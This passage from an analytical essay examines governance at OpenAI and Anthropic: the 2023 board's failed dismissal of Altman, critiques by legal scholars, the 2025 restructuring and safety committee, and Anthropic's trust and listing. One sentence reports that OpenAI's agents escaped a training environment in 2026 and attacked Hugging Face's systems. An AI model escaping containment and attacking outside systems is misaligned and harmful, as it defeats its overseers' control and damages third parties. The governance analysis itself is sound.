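- If V is 5, the board gives in, and society gets 5 instead of 15.

So a board may give in to pressure without being weak or corrupt. Weiss adds that only safety "fundamentalists" could resist all such pressure, and that they would harm society in other ways by minimising risk regardless of what else was lost.

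OpenAI's directors had a harder choice than the board in the model, because the staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft. Even if the directors expected AI built there to be at least as harmful, they might have valued the delay a move would cause.

The directors could have waited to see who would leave. Signing a letter is much easier than changing employers, so some of those who signed might have stayed. But if the directors had guessed wrong, they would have had little chance of getting the staff back.

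If the board had kept to its decision, the charity would still have had its legal powers, its models and a new chief executive, but only the few employees who had not signed the letter threatening to quit. A merger with Anthropic might have given control of the models to people with similar worries about safety, but it would not have brought back the staff.

The board kept the company together by yielding, and the company's legal mission stayed the same. In return, D'Angelo kept his seat, outside lawyers reviewed the dismissal, and Altman stayed off the board for more than three months. But the board's authority suffered lasting damage, because anyone who later considered dismissing Altman would know that the last attempt had failed.

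### Was it the design or the directors?

Weiss doubts that formal control can do what OpenAI wanted from it. Investors who pay in instalments, technology companies that supply computing power, and star founders who can threaten to leave may all have more influence than their votes give them. (Pollman's "Startup Governance" is one of his sources on payment in instalments.) He also questions whether outsiders are competent to protect the public, because they know less about the company than insiders and may miss a danger even when they have no financial reason to ignore it.

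The point about leverage fits OpenAI well, but the point about competence fits less well, at least for technical knowledge, because the company's chief scientist was one of the four who voted to remove Altman. The directors did misjudge how the staff would react. Weiss warns that OpenAI and Anthropic are too small a sample to generalise from, and he accepts that formal control still matters. Without it, the directors could not have removed Altman for the five days he was out.

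Most critics worry that such directors will do too little, but Fried and Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, worry that they may also do too much. Fried and Reiter call these directors "guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Guardians answer to nobody, so they may hurt investors and set back their own cause.

Their precedent is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever ran the finances and operations. This worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and years of litigation followed. In 2022 Unilever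 gave the licensee what he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and the researchers reportedly most concerned about safety later left, including Sutskever and Murati, who started competing companies.

This comparison has some problems. OpenAI's investors had a terrible few days, but the company was worth far more three months later than it had been the year before. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from safety concerns, and Murati described her own complaints as being about management, which makes her an odd example of a safety-minded researcher driven out. Fried and Reiter do allow that the directors may have had other motives, and say only that the crisis "may well have caused, or at least accelerated" these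 departures. (Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.)

The Ben & Jerry's case also supports Weiss. Unilever bypassed the directors in 2022, and in 2025 the brand's new owner, Magnum, imposed term limits that removed the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned, and the former directors are challenging the changes in court. At both companies, the guardians tried something drastic and then lost to people with more practical leverage.

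The Harvard Law Review chapter blames how OpenAI paid people. It starts from "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for how market pressure weakens a company's social commitments. Hart and Zingales were mainly concerned with shareholders in public companies. The chapter argues that the danger at OpenAI came from "superstakeholders", its name for employees and suppliers who are essential to a company and also hold a large stake in its future profits. OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders, who had little power anyway, but had given equity to the people who could shut the company down.

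The share sale makes it plausible that money drove the revolt, but doesn't prove it. Employees on fixed salaries might also have walked out if a board had dismissed a popular chief executive without giving a proper reason. The chapter acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened. Its possible remedies also have problems. A company could give staff more shares if it met safety targets, but somebody would have to measure safety, and a bonus paid after three years would do little about dangers that might appear in twenty.

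A less theoretical explanation is that this particular board did a poor job. Only four people made the decision, and they gave no evidence and almost no warning. The Sudanese relief charity that removed its bishop, by contrast, had spent about two years preparing.

The directors may have had a reason for secrecy, since a warning would have given Altman time to organise. More preparation would not have given them computers or made the employees' shares safe, but it might have changed how many people signed the letter. The staff had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation presented without evidence, while Sutskever's 52-page document stayed private. Any OpenAI board would probably have had trouble removing Altman, but this one likely made it much easier for the opposition to become almost unanimous.

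### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would be a large shareholder without control. One reason seems to have been that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on ending the profit cap.

OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and after talking to them it agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. The final deal, in October 2025, removed the profit cap and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. SoftBank's money helped to end the cap, but the nonprofit kept control because the attorneys general were in a position to object, support that the directors lacked in 2023.

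The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. With two-thirds of the non-Foundation votes, other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but the Foundation can replace anyone they remove. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians are about as independent of investors as before. But the 2023 board also had full control on paper, and its decision did not last.

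The company's certificate of incorporation protects directors from liability when they consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security, as the attorneys general's condition requires. This should reassure directors who fear being sued by investors. It is less clear whether the protection would cover a dismissal like Altman's. Misleading the board about a safety review sounds like a safety issue, but a general loss of trust may not be, and then the directors would have to weigh profits as well. Fried and Reiter expect that directors could read "safety and security" broadly. They also cite Pollman's 2021 article on purpose clauses, which notes how hard it is to write a clause that is both a real commitment and flexible.

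The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee existed before the deal, but the attorneys general insisted that OpenAI keep it and that its chair not sit on the company's board. This improves on 2023 because directors with a safety concern can stop one product without removing the chief executive. Staff are also less likely to walk out over a delayed model than over the loss of their leader.

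But the committee needs reliable information, which the 2023 directors complained they weren't getting. It may also be unable to check what it is told. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, cites doubts about whether the committee has enough staff and resources. It also describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stopping a release can't prevent harm that happens during training, although the committee is also supposed to oversee development.

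The deal also changed who gains from OpenAI's success. Without the cap, employees and Microsoft can earn more from growth, which makes the Harvard Law Review's "superstakeholder" problem worse. The restructuring also raised the Foundation's stake in the operating company from about 2% in 2023 to 26%, with a right to more shares. At the end of 2025, these interests were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). A board that let the company collapse today would therefore also destroy an enormous charitable fund. The directors have more to spend on the mission, but they also have a respectable reason to avoid a confrontation.

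### Two boards with mostly the same members

By October 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, including Altman, and nine of them also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The attorneys general had required the Foundation to add, within a year, a director who was not on the company's board, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline.

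With the larger board, four directors can no longer force a sudden dismissal if everyone votes. Directors who serve on both boards should also know more about the business than the outsiders of 2023 did. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". The drawback is that nearly the same people have to set the company's commercial strategy and then decide, for the charity, whether it has gone too far.

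Recent board appointments point to different priorities. In July 2026 OpenAI added the heads of two banks, Nubank and BNY, to both boards as it considered going public, possibly in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Christiano, by contrast, wrote when he joined that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also joined the safety committee, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*).

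*OpenAI Report Card* also questions how independent some directors are. It cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and says Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. The outside directors of 2023 had no equity in OpenAI, but the rule against holding equity does not cover stakes in its suppliers.

Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI will soon have another crisis like the one in 2023. Its new directors presumably got their seats partly because people expected them to behave differently, and engineers can still take an abandoned project elsewhere. But Fried and Reiter think the risk will rise over time, as it did at Ben & Jerry's, because nobody can predict who will be on the board in twenty years.

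### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, before the crisis at OpenAI. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They elect a majority of its directors through a special class of shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

Investors can overrule Anthropic's trust, unlike OpenAI's Foundation. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, a power its legal advisers call "a kind of failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They say the required majority grows over time, but Anthropic has not published the figure. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the user loops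 found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation in October 2026 and inferred that it is in the unpublished trust agreement.

Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". Unhappy investors can use it to remove the trustees legally, so they have less need to threaten the company from outside. It also makes the trustees less able to resist investors, and the trustees may hold back just because the switch exists.

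Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 gave its founders more formal power as well. They now hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, Anthropic has given formal voting power to the same kinds of people who defeated OpenAI's board without it. This makes a public revolt less likely, but it also makes the trust less likely to take any decision that the founders and employees strongly oppose.

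The trust also keeps its majority only if it fills the seats it controls. In early October 2026, one of its four seats was empty, according to loops. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.
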